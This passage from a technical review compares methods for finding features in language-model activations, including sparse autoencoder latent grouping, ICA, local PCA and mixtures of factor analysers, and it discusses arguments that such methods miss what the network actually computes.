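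Their causal test used PCA rather than the latents. They divided each concept's values into bins, found the average position of each bin in PCA space, and moved an activation gradually from one average to the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly along the way, for instance from words for cold to words for hot. This shows that the model responds to the differences PCA found, but not that the SAE's groups have the same effect or that the model needs the activations to follow a curve.

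The results also bear on how to form the groups. Latents that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and those that shatter it may point in quite different directions, so similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide. Bhalla and colleagues instead model which latents are active together. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if not, they fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics,

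$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j.$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active overall. Once the model has accounted for all the other latents, a positive $J_{ij}$ means two latents tend to be active together, and a negative value means they tend not to be. Capture should produce positive values, shattering should produce negative values, and dilution should produce a mixture. A large positive or negative value can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same manifold.

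They compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups best, while decoder similarity failed to separate them. Nine latents are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since decoder similarity did find the days in GPT-2 and Mistral. But the test shows that failing to find multi-dimensional features with decoder similarity is not evidence that they are absent.

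PCA may work better on projections of the full activations than on the partial reconstructions that Engels and colleagues used. In a second comparison, projecting the full activations onto the span of a group's decoder directions showed the shape more faithfully for both days and colours. The projection keeps information that the encoder loses when it sets latents to zero, but it may also include more of other features that overlap with the same subspace.

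### Whether grouping is justified

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't require latents to form meaningful groups. The analyst assumes after training that they do, then chooses a similarity measure, a threshold and components, and different choices can give different groups. Clustering also normally assigns each latent to one group, although Bhalla and colleagues found latents that respond to a mixture of things. They describe grouping after training as a workaround until better methods exist.

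One reply is that interpreting latents separately also relies on an assumption, that each feature has a single direction. If we interpret the days of the week this way, we miss the order that makes the representation useful. Bhalla and colleagues add that the shape of a manifold varies less between SAEs than individual latents do, so a group may be the more stable object to interpret.

Another reply is to build the groups into training, as mixtures of factor analysers do by fitting local subspaces directly. This makes the assumption explicit and lets the training data influence the groups, but the analyst still has to choose what kind of group to look for.

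The strongest justification for a group of latents is that it can be used to predict results on data that played no part in forming it. Engels and colleagues found Mistral's weekday plane by clustering latents trained on general text, and intervening on the plane then changed the model's answers to arithmetic problems. This justifies the grouping, whatever assumptions led to it. There is much less evidence for groups whose meaning is unknown or only guessed from examples. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model to find a new group that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they only ran steering experiments on concepts they had already labelled. The new group remains a hypothesis about what the model represents until someone intervenes on it.

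## Replacing the large dictionary with independent components or local subspaces

Grouping latents requires training a large dictionary first, but two other methods might serve much of the same purpose without one. Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens the activations, then rotates the axes to make the distribution along each axis as non-Gaussian as possible. A mixture of factor analysers divides the activations into regions and fits a low-dimensional subspace within each, which is close to running PCA separately in each region.

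Part of the case for ICA is that it needs less data and compute than a large dictionary. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, note that the Gemma Scope dictionaries needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens each and, in total, over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. They fitted ICA to one million activations per layer. They also think researchers gave up on ICA too early. For example, Cunningham and colleagues included it as a baseline, but used an off-the-shelf implementation that often fails on language models.

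### Why non-Gaussianity can separate features

PCA makes coordinates uncorrelated, which is weaker than making them independent. In the earlier two-feature example, the coordinates along PC1 and PC2 are uncorrelated but not independent. A value of 0.894 on PC1 means that exactly one feature is present, which rules out 0 on PC2. The strengths of the two features, however, are independent.

ICA assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources and tries to undo the mixing. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain how this is possible when both the sources and the mixture are unknown. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, by the central limit theorem. A projection that mixes two sources is therefore more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source, so ICA can recover the sources by finding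 the least Gaussian projections.

One measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis. For a projection $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

$$\kappa(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3.$$

It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and large for one that usually stays near its mean but is occasionally far from it. A feature that is present with probability $p$, always at the same strength, has $\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$, which is 5.11 for the features in the example. Whitening makes their directions perpendicular, and a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first then has

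$$\kappa(\theta) = 5.11\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

Kurtosis is 5.11 along either feature and 2.56 halfway between them, where the principal components lie. It can therefore distinguish the features from their mixtures, which variance can't do after whitening.

Undoing the whitening gives each component a writing direction and a reading direction. The writing direction is what the component adds to the activation, like a latent's decoder direction. In the example, it is $w_1$ or $w_2$ up to scale. The activation's dot product with the reading direction measures how strongly the component is present. For the first feature, the reading direction is $(1, -0.75)$, which gives 1 on $w_1$ and 0 on $w_2$. ICA can therefore recover features whose directions are not at right angles, which PCA cannot do.

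ICA can separate sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian, because whitened Gaussian data has the same distribution however it is rotated. ICA also doesn't determine the sign or order of the components, so they are not ranked.

Kurtosis can also miss non-Gaussian features. For an on-or-off feature, it rises as the feature gets rarer, reaching 95 when the feature is present 1 per cent of the time. But it is zero when the feature is present about 21 per cent of the time, even though the distribution is still far from Gaussian. Liu and Han fit their components with a different measure, based on the average of $\log\cosh y$, and use kurtosis to describe the results.

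### Getting the algorithm to converge

The standard algorithm, FastICA, adjusts all the axes repeatedly until they stop moving. It rejects the whole fit if even one axis keeps changing, which happens often with language models. Liu and Han make three changes. They rescale every activation to length 1 before centring and whitening, so that massive activations can't dominate the covariance. If the fit still fails the strict rule, they accept it once 95 per cent of the components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable. If it fails this looser rule too, they halve the number of components and start again.

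On a million GPT-2 activations, FastICA converged in 2 of 12 layers without rescaling or the relaxed rule, 6 with the relaxed rule alone, 8 with rescaling alone, and 10 with both.

Rescaling discards the length of each activation, which can carry information. In the two-feature example, an activation with both features has a length of 1.79. Rescaling it to a length of 1 reduces the strength of each feature from 1 to 0.56, so the features' strengths are no longer independent.

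Convergence is also weak evidence that the directions are right. The rescaled fit met the strict rule in 9 layers with 1,000 activations, barely more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and in 8 layers with a million. With only 1,000 points, some directions look non-Gaussian by chance.

### What the components respond to

Liu and Han measured excess kurtosis in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. It was near zero along random directions, higher along SAE decoder directions and highest along ICA directions. ICA's high values are expected because ICA is fitted to find non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more interesting because SAE training doesn't directly optimise for kurtosis.

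However, the comparison is biased towards ICA because Liu and Han projected the activations onto ICA's reading directions but onto the SAEs' decoder directions, which are writing directions. In the two-feature example, projecting onto $w_1$ also picks up 0.6 of the second feature, and the kurtosis drops from 5.11 to 3.12, even though $w_1$ is exactly the right decoder direction. A perfect dictionary would therefore score lower than ICA on this test.

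They also measured how much preceding text each component needs. They kept only the last few tokens of the text and recorded the fewest, up to 11, for which the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This makes sense because a component for a single uncommon word is near zero almost everywhere and very large when the word appears.

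The main evidence for interpretability is an audit of labels. Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Expert annotators proposed a label based on the strongest examples and then tested it on new prompts. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", had a score of −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball". Replacing "after" with "through" changed the score to 1.5. (A component's sign is arbitrary, so the large negative score counts as strong activation.)

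Of the 150 components, 127 received high-confidence labels. A second expert then wrote new prompts for each of the 127, some that should activate the component and some that should not. The results supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. About a third of all 150 components responded mainly to particular words, but others responded to wider context, such as discussions of video games or descriptions of clinical study protocols.

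Eight components had no clear label. Six of these were close to Gaussian as measured by excess kurtosis (between −1.1 and 1.2), so there was little reason to expect them to match a feature.

This is good evidence that the labels predict what activates the components in new text. It doesn't show that ICA is more interpretable than an SAE, because Liu and Han did not put SAE latents through the same audit. The second expert also saw each original label before testing it, and might not have arrived at the same label independently. When the less certain labels are included, the audit fully supported 121 of 150 (81 per cent). The annotators labelled only one sign of each component, and the opposite sign can respond to something different.

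### Overlap with SAE directions and the limit on components

To test whether ICA finds the same directions as an SAE, Liu and Han matched each component with the most similar decoder direction in a public SAE. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and individual values ranged from about 0.1 to 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be about 0.15. The typical overlap is therefore above chance, but well below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan require to treat two latents as the same.

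For the lowest, median and highest match in each model, Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE latent was active on the text that activated the component most strongly. It was active in all six of the median and highest matches and inactive in all three of the lowest.

The two methods also differ in how activity spreads over a sentence. In a GPT-2 example about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on one token or a short span.

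ICA's main limitation is that it returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2. This is a problem under superposition, as in the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane. If those features are independent and equally frequent, the excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, at half the value for a single feature, so kurtosis is no better than variance at finding them. A different measure might vary with direction, but ICA's axes must be perpendicular after whitening, so at most one of the three features could lie on an axis.

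ICA can therefore choose much better axes than PCA, but it can't give every feature its own direction when there are more features than dimensions. Liu and Han found it competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing, but they recommend it as a first look at a model, to help decide where a dictionary is worth training.

### The theory of running PCA region by region

ICA uses one set of axes for all activations, but the useful axes may differ from one part of activation space to another. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove that local PCA is then the most accurate choice. They divide the data into regions and allow an autoencoder to use a separate linear map, plus a constant, in each. For any given division, the squared error is smallest when the autoencoder projects each point onto the leading principal components of its own region:

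$$\hat{x} = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \big(\xi^i_\ell \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\big)\, \xi^i_\ell.$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of region $i$, and $\xi^i_1, \dots, \xi^i_{K_i}$ are its leading principal components. If each extra dimension adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per data point, it is best to keep the components whose variance exceeds $\lambda$. Regions that vary in many ways then get more dimensions than simple ones.

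An SAE also applies a different linear map, plus a constant, in each region of inputs that activate the same latents. But all its regions share one dictionary, so local PCA reconstructs at least as well when the data is divided into the same regions. As Budd and colleagues note, local PCA gains this accuracy by giving up a common vocabulary. A latent has the same decoder direction wherever it is active, but local PCA's first coordinate in one region is unrelated to its first coordinate in another.

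The theorem also compares the methods on the same set of regions, but in practice an SAE can have far more regions than a local method. A TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time, can have up to about $10^{161}$ regions, one for each possible set of active latents. No data set could be large enough to fit a separate PCA in each, so local methods have to use a much coarser division.

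### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this idea to two language models, using a mixture of factor analysers. The model assumes that each activation belongs to a region $k$ and has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, and the columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace. The coordinates $z$ within the subspace follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise is independent in each coordinate of the activation, with variances given by a diagonal matrix $\Psi$ that all regions share. Region $k$ therefore has covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. PCA treats all variance alike, but a factor analyser is meant to capture variation that several coordinates share in $W_k$ and variation confined to one coordinate in the noise.

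To assign an activation to a region, Shafran and colleagues use Bayes' theorem. If a fraction $\pi_k$ of all activations belongs to region $k$, the probability that $x$ came from that region is

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$ is the Gaussian density with that mean and covariance. The region with the nearest centre doesn't always win. A more distant region can be the more probable one if the activation differs from its centre mainly along $W_k$, where the model expects variation.

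Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, just as rotating the principal components within their subspace leaves PCA's reconstruction error unchanged. The data therefore determine the local subspace but not the axes inside it, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole.

The researchers trained twelve mixtures on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with a ten-dimensional subspace per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. The starting centres came from k-means clustering on 4 million activations, and gradient descent then adjusted all the parameters to make the training data as probable as possible.

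These mixtures are more local than an SAE but not always smaller. The largest has one centre and ten directions per region, for a total of 352,000 vectors, whereas the Gemma SAE that Shafran and colleagues used for comparison has about 65,000 latents.

### What centres and local directions capture

A centre usually represents a general topic or a word, and the local directions represent differences within it. One region in Llama covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, while moving it along individual local directions favours fantasy, television or detective stories. A narrower region contains uses of the word "National", and its local directions separate sports leagues, historic registers and political committees.

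Gemma's regions tended to be narrow and tied to particular tokens, while Llama's were mostly broad. Adding regions narrowed them in both models, and variation within a region then depended more on meaning and less on surface form.

Many concepts still span several regions. For instance, Llama's mixture has neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In this comparison, 61 per cent of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, but only 20 per cent shared one with all three. An analyst studying emotion as a whole therefore has to decide which regions belong together, much as they would have to group SAE latents.

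### The interpretability scores

Shafran and colleagues compared how much of a reconstruction is interpretable. Both methods express it as a sum of vectors $v_i$. The mixture uses two, the centre and the displacement from it, whereas an SAE uses one for each active latent. The interpretability fraction is the share of their total length that comes from interpretable vectors,

$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|},$$

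where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of vectors judged interpretable. For example, an interpretable centre of length 9 and an uninterpretable displacement of length 3 would score 0.75. On samples of 50 activations, the mixtures averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

This gap may partly reflect the two methods' different labelling procedures. For each SAE latent, a language model judged whether an existing description was relevant to the text. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts mostly automatically generated labels for latents. A latent could therefore fail only because its description was poor. Liu and Han found one GPT-2 latent whose description mentioned only numbers and symbols in mathematics or code, although the latent also responded to repeated text elsewhere.

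To interpret a mixture's displacement, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace and with the ten farthest points. They counted the displacement as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the farthest points. This test doesn't depend on a description written in advance, and it is probably easier to pass, since nearby activations often come from similar text.

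The scores also depend on how each method splits up the activation. A mixture has only two vectors to interpret, while an SAE may have dozens. A centre's length may include the average activation common to all inputs, whereas an SAE stores that average in its bias, which the fraction leaves out. The result suggests that mixtures give shorter and more readable descriptions, but the difference between 0.96 and 0.29 doesn't show by how much. A fairer comparison would also apply the nearest-neighbour test to the SAE, by checking whether activations with similar latents share a concept.

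### Steering with centres

Shafran and colleagues found that mixtures score above SAEs at localising variables, and they also tried using them to steer a model's writing towards a concept. They tested 250 random centres or latents per layer on continuations of "I think that". For a mixture, they moved the activation part of the way to a centre,

$$x \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k,$$

while for an SAE they added a multiple of a decoder direction. Another language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the concept and how fluent they were. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, at the best of 15 strengths.

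On Gemma, the centres' median score was roughly double that of the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. The gains came from matching the concept more closely, and fluency was usually somewhat lower. ReFT-r1, a method that learns directions from labelled examples, did better than both the centres and the SAEs, as did a prompt telling the model which concept to discuss.

The centres' advantage depends on the type of edit. In a smaller test on layer 18 of Gemma, centres averaged 0.24 when Shafran and colleagues moved the activation towards them, and 0.124 when they added the centre to the activation. SAE latents averaged 0.177 and 0.195 with the same two edits, so they did better than centres only when both methods used addition. Adding a centre makes little sense because it is a location, not a direction, so it was reasonable to use a different edit for each method.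 But the experiment mainly shows that moving an activation towards a typical one for a topic steers the model effectively, and doesn't show that the mixture found better directions.

### What a large dictionary can still do

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can combine directions from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. ICA can also combine components, but under superposition it has too few for each feature to have its own. A mixture model can have many regions, but it normally describes each activation using only one of them.

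This matters when features vary independently. In the two-feature example, a mixture would place centres at zero, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_1 + w_2$, without representing the last as a combination of the other two. Fifteen such features have 32,768 combinations, which is more than the largest mixture has regions, while an SAE could represent them all with 15 latents. A mixture can avoid some of this growth by using its local directions for features that vary within a region. But it treats that variation as Gaussian, so it can't identify the separate feature directions inside the subspace.

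A large dictionary can also have separate latents for rare or specific features that a small set of directions would have to mix together. Liu and Han accept this and recommend SAEs for detailed searches. But more latents don't guarantee more true features, since a dictionary can split one feature across many latents.

The reconstruction results partly favour SAEs. Shafran and colleagues state that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but their figures are mixed. The SAE had lower error than the largest mixture at layer 6 of Gemma (0.592 against 0.800) and layer 22 of Llama (0.038 against 0.045), but higher error at layer 18 of Gemma (4.595 against 4.477) and layer 8 of Llama (0.023 against 0.004).

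At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centres had an error of only 0.007, although it replaces every activation with the nearest centre. Massive activations may explain this. Their values are nearly constant, so a single centre could reproduce most of their contribution to the score.

Mixtures also have a problem with unfamiliar text. If an activation lies outside all the regions in the training data, the mixture still assigns it to one of them, and Shafran and colleagues warn that the reconstruction may then be poor. An SAE may reconstruct the activation better if it is a new combination of familiar features, because the SAE can combine latents that were never active together during training.

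## The argument that neither variance nor sparsity identifies what the network computes

PCA, SAEs, ICA and mixtures of factor analysers choose directions without using information about what later layers read. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that such methods probably find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". They use the first term for directions that give a short description of the data, and the second for the variables that make the network's own computation simplest to describe.

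### Variance that the next layer ignores

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, $x_1$ with variance 100 and $x_2$ with variance 0.01. The next layer computes $y = 50x_2$, which has variance $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$. PC1 lies along $x_1$ and explains 99.99 per cent of the activation's variance, but it contributes nothing to the output, which depends only on PC2.

An SAE with an L1 penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose it has latents pointing in both directions along each coordinate. For a coordinate with value $x$, the loss $(|x| - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest when the latent's strength is $z = |x| - \lambda/2$, or zero if $|x|$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shrinks the first coordinate's values, typically around 10, by only 0.5. The second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its magnitude almost never reaches 0.5, and its latents stay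 at zero.

Whitening would give both coordinates the same variance, but it would not reveal which one the next layer uses. No analysis of these activations alone could reveal that, because another network could have identical activations and use the first coordinate instead.

Even a trained network can carry a lot of unused variation, because its activations inherit structure from the input whether or not the network uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a network whose two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, although the network treats them as unrelated. An analyst would find the curve in the activations and might think it meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a related concern. If latents from a random network can score as well as those from a trained one, a good score doesn't show that a latent reflects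 anything the network learned.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a high-variance direction in layer 10 that GPT-2 makes little use of. This direction, PC1, points almost exactly along the huge activation on the first token. They replaced its value on all later tokens with a value from another text and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 components. An ordinary SAE still reconstructed PC1 faithfully on those tokens.

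### Sparse descriptions in the wrong variables

Sparsity can favour the wrong variables even when the reconstruction is perfect. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a network that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose the two colours and two shapes have perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape needs two active latents per object, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as "red square", needs only one, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. TopK and the L1 penalty therefore both favour the combinations, which no later layer reads.

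Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three elements of each kind were active at once, separate latents would need six active units and combinations would need nine. The SAE would then learn the separate latents because they are sparser, but it would match the network only by coincidence, since the network could still use the combinations.

### Animals and attributes

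In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of informal posts, Bushnaq describes a harder case, in which no dictionary has all the right magnitudes. Dictionary learning usually assumes that each feature has a single value, that a later layer can read this value along one direction, and that the activation is the sum of its features. Anthropic's researchers make the third assumption in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they treat features as "an overcomplete linear basis" for activations. Bushnaq argues that the third assumption doesn't follow from the first two.

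Imagine a language model with features for 1,000 animals, few of which are active at a time. It stores them in a 50-dimensional subspace whose directions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a particular mixture of the attributes. The same activation then has two complete descriptions,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} b_j v_j,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions for animals and attributes, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their strengths. Some circuits read the animal strengths, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies. Both sets of variables are features of the model.

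A dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, but using all 1,050 strengths as coefficients gives $2x$, because the animal terms and the attribute terms each already sum to $x$. Halving every coefficient restores the correct activation, but the elephant latent then has only half the strength that the elephant circuit reads. The other half of the circuit's input appears to come from the 50 attribute latents, and this effect makes every circuit look complicated.

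In practice, sparsity would probably favour the animal latents. If all directions have length 1, representing an elephant takes either one animal latent with a strength of 1, or 50 attribute latents with typical strengths of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$, which add up to about 7. The elephant latent has the right value for circuits that read elephants. But although the dictionary keeps the information about size, no single latent has its value, so a circuit that reads size appears to depend on a thousand animal latents.

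One reader replied that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a common combination of them, because this model can't represent an elephant without its attributes. Bushnaq answered that some circuits respond specifically to that combination. Describing the network only in attributes would give each such circuit 50 connections and make it hard to recognise, much as describing it in neurons would. Bushnaq also suggested a version with 50 more dimensions in which the animals have random directions, so that animals are more than their attributes, and expected the same problem there but had not checked it carefully.

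Another reader proposed choosing the shortest description for each input, so that an unusually cute rabbit would be described as "rabbit" plus "cute". A sparse dictionary could do this, but the magnitudes would still be wrong. Suppose the rabbit direction already includes 0.14 of cuteness and the input adds 1. The "cute" latent would have a strength of 1, but a circuit that reads cuteness would receive 1.14.

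The example shows that good reconstruction and readable features don't guarantee the right coefficients. Bushnaq guesses that this failure is common, because separate circuits have little reason to share one set of directions, but offers no measurements from a real model.

### Combining PCA with gradients

One remedy is to include gradients, which measure how much a later quantity changes when an activation changes slightly. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. The neurons' activations $h$ vary in several directions, but the output $w \cdot h$ depends on only one. PCA on the activations is unlikely to find that direction. A reader pointed out that PCA on the gradients would find it, because the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ is $w$ for every input.

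Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed this idea into a method for whole networks. They start at the last layer and work backwards, repeating four steps:

1. Apply PCA to a layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. For each input, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of the next layer's chosen directions with respect to the whitened coordinates.
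3. Stack these matrices and find their right singular vectors, which rank directions by how strongly they affect the next layer.
4. Drop directions with almost no effect and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

In the variance example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The output is then 5 times the whitened second coordinate, so the gradient is $(0, 5)$. The method drops the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 5, which gives it a variance of 25, the same variance it contributes to the output.

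The method worked fairly well on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, about 14 PCA directions across the five models seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with three from their method. But the method's directions were not consistently easier to interpret than principal components.

On a small image classifier, the method isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. The direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the network's full output. Setting each image's value along this direction to the average for its true group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction.

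The results on GPT-2 were weak. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most others had no clear meaning, and PCA gave very similar results. With either method, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections between neighbouring layers before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, and only slightly more with their own than with PCA. They suspect that their method failed because it cannot return more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is too few under superposition. If so, the failure is only weak evidence against using gradients with a larger dictionary.

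### Training SAEs on the network's output

Braun and colleagues keep the large dictionary but change its training objective. They replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network with its weights frozen, and compare the new predictions $\hat{p}$ with the original ones $p$. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}, p) + \phi \|z\|_1.$$

In the variance example, this SAE would have no reason to spend latents on the first coordinate, since errors there don't affect the output.

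The risk is that the reconstruction produces the right predictions through a different computation. In GPT-2, activations in later layers did differ greatly from the originals. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which also penalises squared errors in all later layers. They compared SAEs at layer 6 that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
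|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The new objectives roughly halved the number of active latents, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The second version did not lower automated interpretability scores. The reduction suggests that ordinary SAEs use many latents for variation that matters little for the output. But the new SAEs were trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures, so the result doesn't show that their directions are closer to the model's features.

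Later experiments give reasons to doubt that training on the output finds the directions the model uses. If it did, pushing activations along those directions should change the model's predictions more than pushing along the directions of ordinary latents. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text. At similar sparsity, the latents trained only on predictions had the smallest effect. Those from the second version also had less effect than ordinary latents for small pushes, though the gap narrowed for larger ones. They caution that equal sparsity may not be a fair basis for comparison, since the new SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same sparsity.

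Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a way to get most of the improvement in prediction loss with less compute. He trained SAEs normally for 475 million tokens, then on both reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. On Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat training on both throughout, except when only 20 latents could be active. Even a very restricted adjustment to a finished SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit. Much of the original error therefore seems to have a simple cause, rather than coming from a choice of entirely wrong latents.

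SAEs trained on both objectives throughout also scored worse on several benchmarks, including SCR and TPP, which Chanin found unreliable. Another was RAVEL, which tests whether an analyst can change one fact about a subject, such as a city's location, without changing others, such as its language. Karvonen notes that these SAEs might still be more faithful to a computation that is harder for people to interpret.

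### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave the dictionary as it is and compare its latents with the language model's weights. Four comparisons describe what each latent does:

- The encoder direction, compared with the vectors for input tokens, indicates which tokens activate the latent.
- The decoder direction, compared with the weights that produce the output, indicates which next tokens the latent makes more likely.
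- The decoder direction, multiplied by the next layer's query weights, indicates how the latent changes what a token attends to.
- The decoder direction, multiplied by the key weights, indicates how the latent changes how much attention the token receives.

By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of latents in two Gemma-2 models pointed towards a coherent group of output tokens, though the exact share depends on cut-offs they chose by inspection. When they set such latents to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score of the associated token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of similar size. Some of this difference follows directly from how they selected the latents, because the residual stream carries the decoder direction to the output weights.

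The attention tests are more informative about internal computation. Removing latents with specialised query roles changed the token's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparison latents. For latents with specialised key roles, the change was 9 to 37 times as large. The weights can therefore identify latents that affect attention even when those latents have no obvious meaning in terms of tokens.

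Liu and Deng's method can't recover what the dictionary has missed. If the SAE in the variance example had no active latent for the second coordinate, the method would have nothing to examine there. The comparisons also leave out the next layer's MLP, so a latent with no role in them may still affect that MLP.

### How much a good reconstruction guarantees

Defenders of unsupervised methods point out that these methods need no prior hypothesis, whereas a supervised search for causal directions needs a variable to search for. Gurnee and colleagues met this difficulty in the line-breaking study. Defenders also argue that a good reconstruction must keep most of what later layers use. If the reconstruction is exact, every later layer computes what it did before, whatever variables the dictionary uses.

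Real reconstructions have errors, and a small error can still be important. If a later layer reads along a vector $r$, the error in what it reads is

$$|r \cdot (x - \hat{x})| \le \|r\|\,\|x - \hat{x}\|.$$

In the variance example, keeping only PC1 gives a typical error of 0.1 and an FVU of 0.01 per cent. But the next layer multiplies that error by 50, so the output is wrong by about 5, which equals its standard deviation. The guarantee holds only if later layers don't strongly amplify the directions that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

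Prediction loss tests this more directly than FVU, but the usual score can make an SAE look better than it is. A reader in Bushnaq's thread gives the example of a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with an SAE, and 13 with the activation set to zero. The SAE recovers 91 per cent of the loss, although a rise from 2 to 3 is severe. Using scaling curves, Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is rough, and Karvonen's short final stage of training would close 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in loss.

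The remaining errors don't seem unusually harmful for their size. Earlier work had found that they change GPT-2's predictions much more than random vectors of the same length. But when Lee and Heimersheim used random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, these had about the same effect as the errors at layer 6, although the match varied between layers.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents are the right variables. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that a network's neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, yet few researchers regard single neurons as its features. One reader replied that the exact division into latents matters little, since the effects of "red square" and "red circle" add up to the effect of "red". Adding the effects is manageable with two shapes, but the animal example would require adding a thousand.

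Experiments also suggest that a list of latents doesn't fully describe an activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that small changes to real activations barely affect the model's output, while small changes to artificial activations built from latents affect it more, even when the artificial activations have realistic statistics. In small models of formal languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most latents had no causal effect on the computation.

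The defence therefore justifies using a dictionary to suggest hypotheses, and a low prediction loss is good evidence that the dictionary has kept most of the information the network normally needs.

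## Whether sparse latents describe activations better than principal components

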